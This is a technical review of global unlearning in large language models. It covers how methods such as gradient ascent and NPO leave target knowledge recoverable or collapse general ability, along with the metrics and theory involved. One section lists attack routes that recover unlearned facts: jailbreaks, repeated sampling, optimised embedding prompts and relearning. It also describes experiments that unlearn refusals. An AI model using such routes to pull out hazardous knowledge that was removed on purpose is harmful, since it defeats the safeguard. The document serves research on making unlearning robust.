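# How global unlearning fails: knowledge that stays recoverable and general ability that collapses

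## Global unlearning and its two ways of failing

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen training data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The models discussed here are large language models (LLMs), networks that predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What an LLM learns from a document is spread over billions of numerical weights, so nobody can delete it like a row in a database. Among the things people want removed, *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists private data that European and Californian law lets people withdraw, copyrighted novels, and knowledge that could help with a biological weapon.

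Most unlearning methods train the model further, using an objective altered to remove the target knowledge. A method is global if it may change every weight. Global unlearning can fail in two ways. In residual recall, the target knowledge can still be obtained by some route that the training did not cover. In utility collapse, the model loses general ability or fluency along with the target knowledge.

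A made-up novelist can illustrate both failures. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then trained smaller models on the result. Because the authors are invented, a model can only have learned about them from this data. Suppose a developer wants the model to forget one of them, Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction.

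In residual recall, the unlearned model replies "I do not know" when the developer asks the training question, which genre Montenegro predominantly writes in, but answers "historical fiction" when asked which shelf a bookshop should put her novels on. If the developer trains harder, the model can break. In the TOFU experiments, an unlearned model was asked about the career plans of another invented author, Raven Marais. It began a sentence about a successful series and then repeated the word "running". Maini and colleagues also saw gibberish on questions about real authors and world facts, after as few as two passes over the forget data. When unlearning succeeds, the model responds as if it had never heard of Montenegro, offering a fluent guess such as "romance", and answers questions about everybody else as before.

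But even a model never trained on the name will sometimes guess "historical fiction" correctly. One correct answer therefore does not prove that any knowledge survived unlearning, so researchers need a standard of comparison.

### Forget set, retain set and the scope of an update

The forget set holds the examples whose influence or content the developer wants to remove, here Montenegro's 20 questions and answers. The retain set holds the examples on which the model should keep its behaviour; formally, it is all the rest of the training data. Running the original training procedure on the retain set alone produces the retrained model, which by construction is not influenced by the forget set. This is feasible in TOFU because the model learns about the fictional authors during fine-tuning, a short round of further training on an existing model, and researchers need only repeat that round without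 Montenegro's examples. Hardly anyone can produce the retrained model for knowledge that a commercial model picked up in its first, enormous training run.

Many methods share one objective, which Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, write as a sum. Let ℓ be the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The method then looks for weights that minimise

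(average of ℓ_f over the forget set) + λ × (average of ℓ over the retain set)

Here ℓ_f is a forget loss, which differs from method to method, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. A second formula describes which weights the method may touch:

θ_u = θ_o + w ⊙ Δ

The original weights are θ_o, the unlearned weights are θ_u, and Δ is the change given by the unlearning objective. The vector w has one entry between 0 and 1 for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The update is global when every entry of w is 1. A localized update sets many entries to 0. For example, SalUn changes only the weights to which the loss on the forget set is most sensitive.

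Setting w = 1 allows a weight to change, but training may still leave most weights almost where they were. Because w does not depend on the prompt, even a localized edit applies to every input the model later receives. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also points out that objective and scope can be chosen independently. Developers can use the same loss to train all the weights, some of them, or small modules added to the model, so a method's name does not show whether a given experiment was global.

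### Five common methods

Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training by raising the prediction loss on the forget set, which makes the correct answers less probable. It has no retain term (λ = 0). Because the loss has no upper limit, training has no natural stopping point, and the weights can drift ever further from their original values.

Gradient difference (GradDiff) combines the same gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. In the TOFU experiments, Maini and colleagues drew one random retain example for every forget example so that compute scaled with the size of the forget set.

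Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow the collapse of general ability. It lowers the probability of each forget-set answer relative to its probability under the original model, and the updates shrink once the answer has become much less likely. The loss cannot fall below a fixed value, and experimenters usually add a retain term to it.

*Simplicity Prevails* (2024) proposes SimNPO, a simplification of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model and instead adjusts for the length of the answer. In the paper's tests on forgetting 5 percent of the TOFU authors, SimNPO beat NPO on both forgetting and utility.

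Representation misdirection (RMU) disturbs the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing an output, when the input is forget-set text, and holds them steady on other text. RMU is a borderline case of global unlearning because it usually trains only some layers. By the formula, its w is therefore mostly zero, but every prompt passes through the changed layers, and researchers routinely test RMU alongside the global methods.

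### Removing data and removing knowledge

Researchers use "unlearning" for two different aims. In data removal, the aim is a model that behaves like one retrained without the removed data, while in knowledge removal it is a model from which nobody can obtain the target knowledge. Older work on unlearning in classifiers aimed at data removal. Qiu and colleagues observe that LLM researchers can rarely retrain a model for comparison, and they restate the goal as a model that no longer memorises the content of the forget set and preserves all other content.

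Zhang and colleagues treat imitating the retrained model as the stronger goal. A model that answers "I do not know" to everything, or babbles, may satisfy someone who only wants it to stop producing certain content, but no retrained model behaves like that. In another respect data removal is the weaker goal, because it allows a model to infer facts it was meant to forget from data it was meant to keep. If the retain set includes a list of winners of a prize for historical novels, with Montenegro on it, a retrained model can work out her genre from the list. This counts as a failure under knowledge removal but not under data removal, since nothing of the forget set remains in the model.

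Which aim applies depends on why someone asked for the unlearning. A person who withdraws a document from the training data has a claim about that document. A developer who wants a model to be useless to a weapon builder cares about what the model can produce, whatever the source. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, demand "true forgetting" for hazardous knowledge, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. That definition looks too weak for the developer's purpose, because a model retrained without a weapon recipe may still be able to derive it from textbooks that remain in the training data.

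Unlearning is also harder when a request names a whole person or subject rather than a text. According to Qiu and colleagues, developers usually handle a request about a person by collecting sample texts and unlearning those. Facts about the person that are missing from the samples are removed only if the effect of the training happens to spread to them.

### Three kinds of indirect route

An indirect route is any way of reaching the target other than the prompts used in unlearning. It helps to sort these routes by where the answer comes from.

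Some recovery routes use a different input to bring out a fact the model still stores. Examples are the bookshop question, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restraints), and chained questions, which identify Montenegro through one of her books instead of by name. Repeated sampling can also recover a stored fact. Most tests use greedy decoding, where the model always emits its most probable next token. Maini and colleagues warn of an "illusion of forgetting", in which the greedy answer becomes wrong but the right answer keeps its old probability. If the right answer has a probability of 0.2 on each draw, ten draws have about an 89% chance of producing it at least once. Attackers with access to the model's internals can also optimise the numerical vectors that normally represent words, creating prompts that no one could type.

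A model may also infer the target from other facts after the target itself has been removed, as with the prize list. A model retrained without the target data can make the same inference, so experimenters who have one can use it to distinguish inference from knowledge that was never removed.

The remaining ways to recover unlearned knowledge change the model's weights. One is relearning, in which the knowledge returns after further training, sometimes on very little text. Another is compressing the model. If the new training text contains the target knowledge, even a model never trained on text about Montenegro would learn her genre from it. Recovery after such training is therefore evidence that the model retained the knowledge only if it happens faster, or goes further, than in a model that never learned it.

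### How researchers score the two failures

The simplest score for residual recall is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that reappear in the model's answer in the same order. The TOFU reference for Montenegro is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", ten words. A model that repeats this sentence with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction" matches eight of them and scores 0.8 despite getting the genre wrong, while the correct answer "historical fiction" on its own scores only 0.2.

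Zero is the wrong target because so much of the ROUGE-L score depends on phrasing. Meta's Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on samples of the TOFU data before training on any of the authors in the dataset, and 0.98 afterwards. A method that lowers the score to 0.03 has made the model write stranger text than it would if it had never learned about them. Several papers, including one by Prenkaj and colleagues, nevertheless report "forgetting" as one minus ROUGE-L, which ranks 0.03 as a better result than 0.36.

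TOFU's forget quality is meant to measure directly how closely an unlearned model resembles the retrained one. It is based on the truth ratio, which is computed for every question in the forget set. This ratio is the average probability the model gives to five wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrased right answer, with a correction for length. A value well below 1 means the model gives the right answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two models' truth ratios and returns a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

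A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the size of the gap between the tested model and the retrained one. Maini and colleagues tested a model that had learned all the authors and undergone no unlearning. Its p-value was 5 × 10⁻⁴ on the 1 percent forget set, which has 40 questions, and about 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10 percent set, which has 400. By the formula in their appendix, those p-values correspond to a gap of about 0.45 on the small set and under 0.4 on the large one. The model was no closer to the retrained one on the small set, but having fewer questions made the difference harder to detect, so a pass at 0.05 is weaker evidence of unlearning there.

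The base model had never read about any of the 200 authors, so it fully meets the aim of knowledge removal. Yet it scored 0.003, 0.030 and 0.165 against the three retrained models on the 10, 5 and 1 percent sets, failing the 0.05 threshold on the first two. This is probably because the retrained models had learned the pattern of answers about the remaining authors and the base model had not. Forget quality therefore measures data removal, and a low value does not show that the target is still in the model.

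*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compares unlearned and retrained models question by question and finds that forget quality also depends strongly on whether the experimenter uses the original reference answers or the paraphrases.

Two other benchmarks, RWKU and WMDP, come without a retrained model and focus more on knowledge removal. RWKU tests what a model still knows about real, well-known people, using fill-in-the-blank sentences, then plain questions, then adversarial prompts. It also asks about closely related people the model should still know about. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and a score near that means the model no longer reliably picks the right option in that format.

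TOFU measures general ability with a composite score called model utility. It combines three measures (probability of the right answer, ROUGE-L recall and a rescaled truth ratio) on three sets of questions: the retained fictitious authors, real authors, and world facts. The composite is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so one very low value lowers it sharply. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 give a utility of 0.08. Even before unlearning, models score well below 1. The four that Prenkaj and colleagues used started between 0.41 and 0.52, so a utility of 0.2 means roughly half the original level.

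Perplexity and MMLU are more general measures. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token on ordinary text, and it rises as the model gets worse at predicting normal language. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. It doesn't require the model to write connected text, so a steady MMLU score doesn't rule out damage to fluency. RWKU adds a separate measure of how varied the generated text is.

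### Why one score is never enough

Before unlearning, a model has perfect utility and has forgotten nothing. At the other extreme, Prenkaj and colleagues report NPO and SimNPO runs on the 10 percent TOFU task with a forgetting score of 0.97 and a utility of 0.00. They were comparing these methods with their own and had an interest in weak baselines, but the point does not depend on their results, because a model that cannot answer any question also cannot give an answer it was meant to forget, such as "historical fiction".

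Forget quality gives only partial protection against this. Maini and colleagues caution that a model producing gibberish may give right and wrong answers similar tiny probabilities and so pass the test. But when they tested a model with random weights, it failed with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10 percent set, as bad as no unlearning at all. Presumably the ratio between those probabilities is nearly the same on every question for a random network, whereas it varies for the retrained model. Some of their gradient-ascent models, however, scored close to the retrained model on forget quality even though their utility was badly reduced. Whether a badly damaged model passes may therefore depend on how it was damaged and when training stopped.

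A method can also fail in both ways at once. When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the 5 percent task, forget quality rose for a while, peaked below 0.05 and then fell to almost nothing, and utility collapsed in the same run. The model no longer wrote usable text and was still easy to tell from one that had never seen the authors. The biographies may still be in the weights even though the model writes gibberish, since further training might restore the facts together with the fluency.

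## Mathematical analysis of the two failures

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because its loss has no lower bound. The loss is the average of log π_θ(y|x) over the forget set, where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to answer y after prompt x. Each halving of the probability of "historical fiction" lowers the loss by another 0.69, whether the drop is from 0.8 to 0.4 or from one in a billion to one in two billion.

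### Why the updates do not shrink

An unbounded loss would do little harm if the updates faded once the model had forgotten the answer. Zhang and colleagues use a simple classifier to show that they don't. The classifier multiplies an input vector x by its weights to get one score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total, so that the resulting probabilities sum to 1. If p is the probability of the correct class, the gradient of the GA loss with respect to that class's weights is

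(1 − p) x

Ordinary training has a gradient of the same size and opposite sign. Its updates shrink as the model learns an example, because the factor 1 − p approaches zero. Under gradient ascent, the factor grows as the answer becomes less likely. It is 0.02 when the model gives the answer a probability of 0.98, and close to 1 when that probability is near zero. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on examples whose answers are already unlikely, which least need further unlearning.

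The same factor makes ascent slow to start. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) describes a related problem in models with enough weights to fit all their training data exactly. The gradients of the loss vanish at such a fit, so unlearning methods that perturb those gradients have no gradient to work with. A language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly 1, so ascent does start, but a learning rate that hardly moves the model in the first few steps may be destructive twenty steps later.

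Zhang and colleagues turn the example into a theorem about logistic regression, a model that converts a weighted sum of the inputs into the probability of one of two labels. They assume that there are no more forget examples than weights, that the forget inputs are linearly independent, and that the inputs and the starting weights have limited length. They also assume that any two forget inputs are nearly orthogonal, so that a step on one example barely changes the model's score on another. Distance from the start means the combined change in the scores of the forget examples (the square root of the sum of squares). For n forget examples and steps of size η, the distance after t steps is

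- under GA, between C₁ηt/√n and C₂ηt/√n
- under NPO, between C₁√n · log(1 + C₂ηt/n) and C₁√n · log(1 + C₃ηt/n)

The constants differ between the two lines but do not depend on t. Doubling the number of steps doubles the distance under GA but eventually adds only a fixed amount under NPO.

In the proof for GA, each step changes the score of a forget example by roughly (η/n)(1 − p) times the squared length of its input. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the other examples together change the score by at most half that amount. Since 1 − p only grows as the example becomes less probable, no step is smaller than a fixed minimum, so the distance grows at least in proportion to t.

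The theorem covers only the distance and does not involve a retain set. In a logistic model, every unlearning step is a combination of the forget inputs, so the prediction for a retain input orthogonal to all of them stays the same however long training runs. The model loses general ability only if the forget examples also overlap with other inputs. Language models presumably have plenty of overlap, since a sentence about Montenegro uses the same grammar and mostly the same words as a sentence about anyone else.

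### What the NPO weight does

NPO's slower growth comes from a single factor in its gradient. Write r for π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), the probability of the answer now divided by its probability under the original model. The NPO loss is (2/β) times the average of log(1 + r^β) over the forget set, where β is a positive constant that the experimenter chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Differentiating log(1 + r^β) gives β r^β / (1 + r^β) times the gradient of log π_θ, and the β cancels against the 2/β in front. The NPO gradient for each example is therefore the GA gradient multiplied by

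W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β) = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

Before unlearning, r = 1 and W = 1, so NPO starts out exactly like gradient ascent. The table gives W at β = 0.1 as the answer becomes less probable. Its last column assumes a ten-token answer whose tokens all lose probability equally.

| log r | W under NPO | Weight under GA | Probability of each token, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
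| −10 | 0.54 | 1 | 37% |
| −50 | 0.013 | 1 | 0.7% |

The logarithm in the theorem comes from W. Suppose each GA step lowers the log-probability of an answer by 1 and each NPO step lowers it by W. After 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, GA has lowered it by 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and NPO by about 29, 53 and 76. A smaller β delays the slowdown, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the NPO gradient becomes the GA gradient as β goes to zero.

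NPO thus gives the developer much more time before the model breaks, but the model still diverges, because a logarithm also grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues think some divergence may be unavoidable in any method meant to undo training. In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that NPO remains unstable because it is still a reweighted form of gradient ascent (GA). They are proposing a rival method, and their TOFU results do not settle whether NPO is unstable. On Llama-2-7B, utility was 0.635 before unlearning, 0.632 after NPO and 0.633 after plain GA, so the model had not collapsed under either method.

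A small W does not mean that the fact is gone. W depends only on the probability of one stored answer after one stored prompt, and that probability is a product over tokens. Training can reduce the product by making the opening words improbable. If the model becomes unlikely to begin its reply with "Carmen Montenegro" but would still continue "writes in the genre of" with "Historical Fiction", then r is small, W is small and training on this example has almost ended. The formula does not include the bookshop question. NPO can therefore keep a model fluent and stable while leaving the fact recoverable through other prompts.

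### Measuring the damage at each step

The theorem bounds how far a model moves, not how much harm the movement does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, estimate the harm in a real language model with a quantity they call the gradient effect, or G-effect. It is the dot product of two gradients:

G-effect = ∇R · ∇L_u

L_u is the unlearning loss, and R measures the model's performance on whatever data the experimenter wants to check. Wang and colleagues use the ordinary prediction loss for R. A small training step of size η on L_u changes R by about −η times the G-effect, so a negative G-effect means that the step makes predictions on that data worse. A good unlearning method should have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or more on other data. Some small step satisfies both conditions unless the gradients on the two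 sets of data point in exactly the same direction, so a single small unlearning step does not have to cause collapse.

Every existing objective that Wang and colleagues examined harmed performance on data outside the forget set. When they ran gradient ascent on the 5 percent TOFU task with Llama-2-7B for about 60 steps, the G-effect on the forget set fell from near zero to about −350,000, and the G-effect on other data fell on a similar scale. Most of the harm came between steps 20 and 40. The values then returned towards zero, but the model had not recovered, because each value measures only the change made by one step and the earlier losses remained.

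Wang and colleagues attribute these extreme values to what they call inverse confidence. The gradient of log p equals 1/p times the gradient of p, so a token that already has a low probability gets a large multiplier, such as 1,000 when p is 0.001. This account seems incomplete because the gradient of p shrinks as p does. With a softmax output, the derivative of p with respect to the token's logit is p(1 − p). The 1/p cancels the p, leaving 1 − p, which never exceeds 1 and is the same factor as in the classifier.

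Yet the gradients in Llama did become very large. For gradient ascent, L_u is minus R on the forget set, so the G-effect there equals minus the squared length of the gradient. A value of −350,000 corresponds to a length of about 590. Part of the rise from near zero must come from 1 − p moving towards 1. The rest probably comes from the layers below the output, where backpropagation multiplies the gradient by weights and activations that training has altered. Gradient ascent can therefore be more violent in a deep network than in Zhang and colleagues' classifier, where the push is steady.

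To fix this, Wang and colleagues multiply each token's term in the loss by p^α, with α chosen by the experimenter. At α = 1 this weight cancels the 1/p factor in the gradient, so a token's effect on the update shrinks as the token becomes improbable. Unlike NPO, which limits updates for whole answers by comparing them with the original model, this method weights each token separately, without that comparison. In their test it did considerably less harm to other data relative to its effect on the target. They describe the method as a form of early stopping, and note that even plain gradient ascent can do more good than harm if it stops soon enough.

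The G-effect can also be computed for one group of layers at a time. A transformer, the type of network behind current LLMs, processes text through a stack of layers. Under gradient ascent, the values were much larger in the shallow layers, nearest the input, than in the middle and deep ones. They were negligible in the input embedding, which converts tokens to vectors, but large in the final layer that produces the logits, where they did not return to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that this final layer was rescaling its outputs, which kept lowering a loss that has no lower bound. They interpret the large values in the shallow layers as distortion of general knowledge, because earlier research places general knowledge there and context-specific knowledge deeper. The measurement shows only that changes in the shallow layers contributed most to the worsening predictions, which would also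 be expected because every later layer works on what the early ones produce.

### Where the probability goes

Residual recall has a simpler mathematical cause. The only model outputs that affect the GA and NPO losses are the probabilities of the stored answers after the stored prompts. Suppose two models give the same probabilities to Montenegro's 20 answers, but only one can answer the bookshop question. Their forget losses are identical, so training does not favor the model that cannot answer it.

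Adding a retain term does not necessarily push the model toward one retrained without the forget data either. Block and colleagues point out that an overparameterized model may already fit the retain set perfectly before unlearning starts, so the retain loss is equally low for the original model and the retrained one. They therefore define the goal of unlearning as the simplest model that fits the retained data.

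Lowering the probability of one answer also raises the total probability of the others, because the probabilities must sum to 1. One GA step of size η, applied directly to the logits, lowers the target's logit by η(1 − p) and raises the logit of every other output by η times its current probability. The most probable alternative therefore gains the most. The table shows one step with η = 1 on a target that the model has almost forgotten, with all the minor outputs treated as one.

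| Output | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Target answer | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Most probable alternative | 0.600 | 0.680 |
| Next alternative | 0.300 | 0.252 |
| All others | 0.099 | 0.068 |

The target's probability could fall by at most 0.001, yet the leading output gained 0.08, nearly all of it from outputs that nobody asked the model to forget. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) states formally that, for a single prediction, the step always raises the probability of the non-target output that was most probable beforehand, and raises it more when the target was already improbable. *SPS* (2026) describes the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where training rewards some of a model's answers and penalises others. Penalising an improbable token barely changes that token's probability but concentrates probability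 on the dominant tokens, and the model's outputs become less varied.

If the developer suppresses "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", the next most likely response may well be "Montenegro mainly writes historical fiction", which states the same fact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports measurements consistent with this concern. Both GA and NPO at first raised the likelihood of high-probability responses close in meaning to the target. The effect faded under GA as the model degraded, but it lasted under NPO, and the unlearned model's answers stayed markedly closer in meaning to the target than a retrained model's. NPO's stability therefore also preserves the fluent paraphrases that collapse would have destroyed.

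Shankar and colleagues call this redistribution a mathematical consequence of softmax that affects every method based on next-token prediction loss. The probability does have to go somewhere, but softmax does not determine where. It could as easily go to "romance" if that were the next most likely word. Researchers have to measure whether a paraphrase gains probability in each model.

Squeezing may also help explain collapse. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength against answers the model has already stopped giving, and each step further raises the probability of whichever output is already most likely. Huang and colleagues define collapse as a single output having a probability close to 1 after almost every context. The TOFU model that repeated "running" had at least come close to this for one prompt. The effect can spread to all prompts only through the weights they share, which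 the single-prediction analysis leaves out.

### Ascent moves away from retraining

The methods so far lower the probability of the target as if lower were always better. A different goal is to match a model retrained on only the retain set. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) writes gradient-based unlearning as minimising the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss. At ρ = 0 this is retraining on the retain set, but any positive ρ also rewards higher loss on the forget set, which retraining does not do.

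*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) studies what this push does, starting with a forget set drawn at random from the training data. The retrained model has never seen this set, so its accuracy there should match its accuracy on a test set. The probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of forget examples. For 400 examples and a gap of 10 percentage points, that is below 0.1 percent. A method that drives accuracy on a random forget set far below test accuracy has therefore almost certainly moved the model away from the retrained one.

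The bound assumes independent examples, so it does not apply directly to TOFU, where the 400 questions of the 10 percent task concern only 20 authors. If each author counts as one example, n = 20 and the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. The underlying idea still applies, because the retrained model answers questions about the forgotten authors as it would about any author absent from its training data.

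Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also analyse logistic regression, using an exponential loss so that the equations can be solved. They compare the solutions reached by training on all the data, by retraining, and by combining descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set. In their simplest case, each group of examples shares one feature that always predicts the correct label, and the weight on that feature increases with a simple quantity.

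Suppose 20 of 90 retain examples and 1 of 10 forget examples have the feature. The original model's weight is 21/100, or 0.21. Retraining raises it slightly to 20/90, or 0.22, because the feature is slightly more common among the examples that remain. Descent-ascent subtracts the feature's share of the forget set from its share of the retain set, which lowers the weight to 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12. Every step towards the descent-ascent solution takes the model further from the retrained one, so early stopping cannot help, and leaving the model alone would have been better. The result depends on the proportions. If 9 of the 10 forget examples had the feature, retraining would also lower the weight, and ascent would start in the right direction.

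The proofs by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues cover random forget sets, logistic regression and small nonlinear examples. Their evidence on full-sized networks is experimental and comes from image classifiers. Shankar and colleagues overstate this work when they cite it as a proof that gradient ascent systematically fails to achieve forgetting in overparameterized networks and leaves internal representations largely intact. The main experiments compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained models, not their internal representations. Most runs of gradient ascent, with or without descent on the retain set, either barely changed the model or badly damaged it. Some runs appeared to forget ten random images without serious damage, but a developer could have found them only by choosing the learning rate and stopping time after comparing the results with the retrained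 models, which do not exist in practice.

### Why training order rules out a general guarantee

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) claims that even with a well-chosen stopping time, no local method that ignores a model's training history can always match retraining, because the outcome depends on the order in which the model learned its data. Yu and colleagues call a method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent is therefore local even when it is a global update that changes every weight. NPO and SimNPO without a retain term are also local, while GradDiff is not.

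Their theorem concerns overparameterized linear regression. Two models train on datasets A and B, one in the order A, B and the other in the order B, A. At each stage a penalty keeps the weights close to those from the previous stage, so the models end up with slightly different weights. Both then undergo the same gradient ascent on the squared error over k forget examples, whose inputs form the rows of a matrix X. Each step adds (2η/k)Xᵀ(Xθ − y) to the weights θ, where y holds the correct answers. When one model's update is subtracted from the other's, y drops out, and the difference Δ between their weights after t steps is

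Δ_t = (I + (2η/k)XᵀX)^t Δ_0

where I is the identity matrix. The part of Δ that affects predictions on the forget inputs grows by a constant factor or more at every step, and the rest stays as it was. Predictions on ordinary test inputs drift apart exponentially as a result. If the growth rate in the theorem's bound is 5 percent a step, 100 steps multiply the guaranteed squared difference between the models' predictions by about 17,000. Eventually the two models are too far apart for both to lie close to a single retrained model.

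One could object that the retrained model would also depend on training order, so each history should have its own target. This objection eventually fails because the two targets are a fixed distance apart, while the unlearned models separate without limit. But the theorem adds little in the long run, because gradient ascent on a squared error drives even one model away from every fixed target, unless the model fitted the forget set perfectly to begin with. (This divergence is exponential, rather than linear as in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, because the gradient of the squared error keeps growing with the error.) Developers stop long before that point. The argument's practical relevance therefore depends on whether history already matters in the first few steps, which Yu and colleagues tested experimentally.

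They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages stayed in the same order. Every model then unlearned the refusals for one pass by GA, NPO or SimNPO. The table shows how much GA lowered the average log-probability of the refusal and 20 rephrasings of it. The 13- and 14-billion-weight models unlearned at half the learning rate, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

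| Stage at which the model learned the refusals | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

Models that had just learned the refusals were the slowest to lose them, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. In the largest Qwen model, refusals even became more probable on average. The score includes rephrasings, so squeezing could be the cause, but the average isn't enough to tell. Of their 15 combinations of model and method, Yu and colleagues count only Qwen2.5-1.5B under SimNPO as an exception. By their scores, Qwen2.5-14B under SimNPO is also an exception, because it lost more when the refusals came last than when they came first or second.

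The factor 1 − p offers a partial explanation, since a freshly learned answer has a high probability and hence a small gradient. It cannot be the full explanation, because Yu and colleagues found pairs of Llama models that began with nearly identical predictions and still diverged. Side effects also depended on training order. For Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B, the change in accuracy on a mathematics test differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

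In the standard TOFU procedure, unlearning starts immediately after the model learns the authors, as in the bottom row of the table. Because of the recency effect, a learning rate and stopping time that suit TOFU may be far too aggressive for something a model learned several stages earlier.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether training order affects where the probability goes. They taught Llama-3.2-3B three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts: two differently worded answers that complied and one refusal. They repeated this in six different orders, each time using gradient ascent afterward to remove one of the two compliant wordings. After four of the orders, only the targeted wording lost probability. After the other two, its paraphrase also lost probability, and both ended below the refusal. In this small experiment, training order affected whether unlearning removed the meaning of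 an answer or only one wording of it.

These experiments show that models trained on the same data diverge within a few steps of identical unlearning. They do not show how far any unlearned model was from the ideal, because none of them included a retrained model. Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: it uses only forget-set gradients, it works without knowing the training history, and it matches retraining. Their argument does not cover methods with a retain term, but the amount of retained data those methods need tends to grow with the variety of what the model should keep.

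### From linear models to transformers

Three of these results depend only on the loss and the output probabilities, so they hold for any network with a softmax output, including transformers. The GA loss has no lower bound, NPO's gradient is GA's gradient multiplied by W, and any probability an answer loses must go to other outputs.

The results about where training ends up are proved for linear models. Zhang and colleagues derived their growth rates for logistic regression, as Mavrothalassitis and colleagues did their closed-form solutions. Yu and colleagues proved their exponential separation for linear regression, and only under gradient ascent, not NPO. In all these models, each input is a fixed vector, so the overlap between a forget example and a retain example never changes. A transformer computes internal vectors for each text, and unlearning changes them. Overlap can therefore grow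 or shrink during training, and the linear formulas cannot be used to predict which. Yu and colleagues' experiments show that dependence on training order carries over to language models, but not that the separation is exponential there.

Huang and colleagues give a convergence theorem that is not restricted to linear models. They show that ordinary gradient descent does not lead to collapse if the loss is smooth, bounded below and free of bad local minima. Their method relies on this result by first training a model to memorise the forget set more strongly, then moving the original weights in the opposite direction. The theorem covers the memorising model but not the final one, which comes from extrapolation, and they report that utility drops if they extrapolate too far.

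According to Shankar and colleagues, Garg and colleagues show in three theorems that gradient ascent in transformers drives values in the feedforward layers towards infinity, with weights and gradients growing without bound. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues train small added modules whose output passes through a sine function, which stays between -1 and 1. They report stable training at 70 billion weights, where the usual modules diverged. This bound addresses collapse but does not change the forget loss, so a paraphrase or an indirect question may still bring out the answer.

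## Training runs at increasing update strength

A developer can strengthen an unlearning update by training for more steps, raising the learning rate, giving the forget loss more weight, enlarging the forget set, or processing deletion requests one after another. Global unlearning is practical only if some range of strengths removes the target and spares general ability, and if a developer can find that range without a retrained model for comparison. The theorems about linear models describe how fast a model moves away from its starting point, but only training runs can show at what strength a real language model's general ability collapses.

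### The 2024 TOFU runs

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tracked GA, NPO and several variants throughout training runs on TOFU. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs (passes over the forget set) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, in batches of 32, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Because every run had ten epochs, a larger forget set meant more updates, about 12 for the 1 percent split, 62 for the 5 percent and 125 for the 10 percent.

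On the 1 percent split, forget quality under GA peaked at the sixth step and then fell steeply. It also peaked at the sixth step and then fell under GradDiff, so the retain loss did not delay the decline. On the 5 and 10 percent splits, forget quality under GA never reached 0.05 before it collapsed, and GradDiff did no better. Under NPO, forget quality rose for several epochs and then stayed level. Three versions of NPO came close to perfect forget quality on the 1 percent split, and only NPO-based methods passed 0.05 on the 5 percent split. On the 10 percent split, only NPO with a retain loss passed 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility.

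These curves fit the theory, in which GA diverges linearly and NPO logarithmically, but the learning-rate schedule probably contributed to the plateau. The rate rose during the first epoch and then declined linearly to the end of the run, so later steps were smaller for every method, though GA still broke the model. With NPO, the shrinking weight W also made later updates smaller, and the TOFU curves do not separate its effect from the schedule's.

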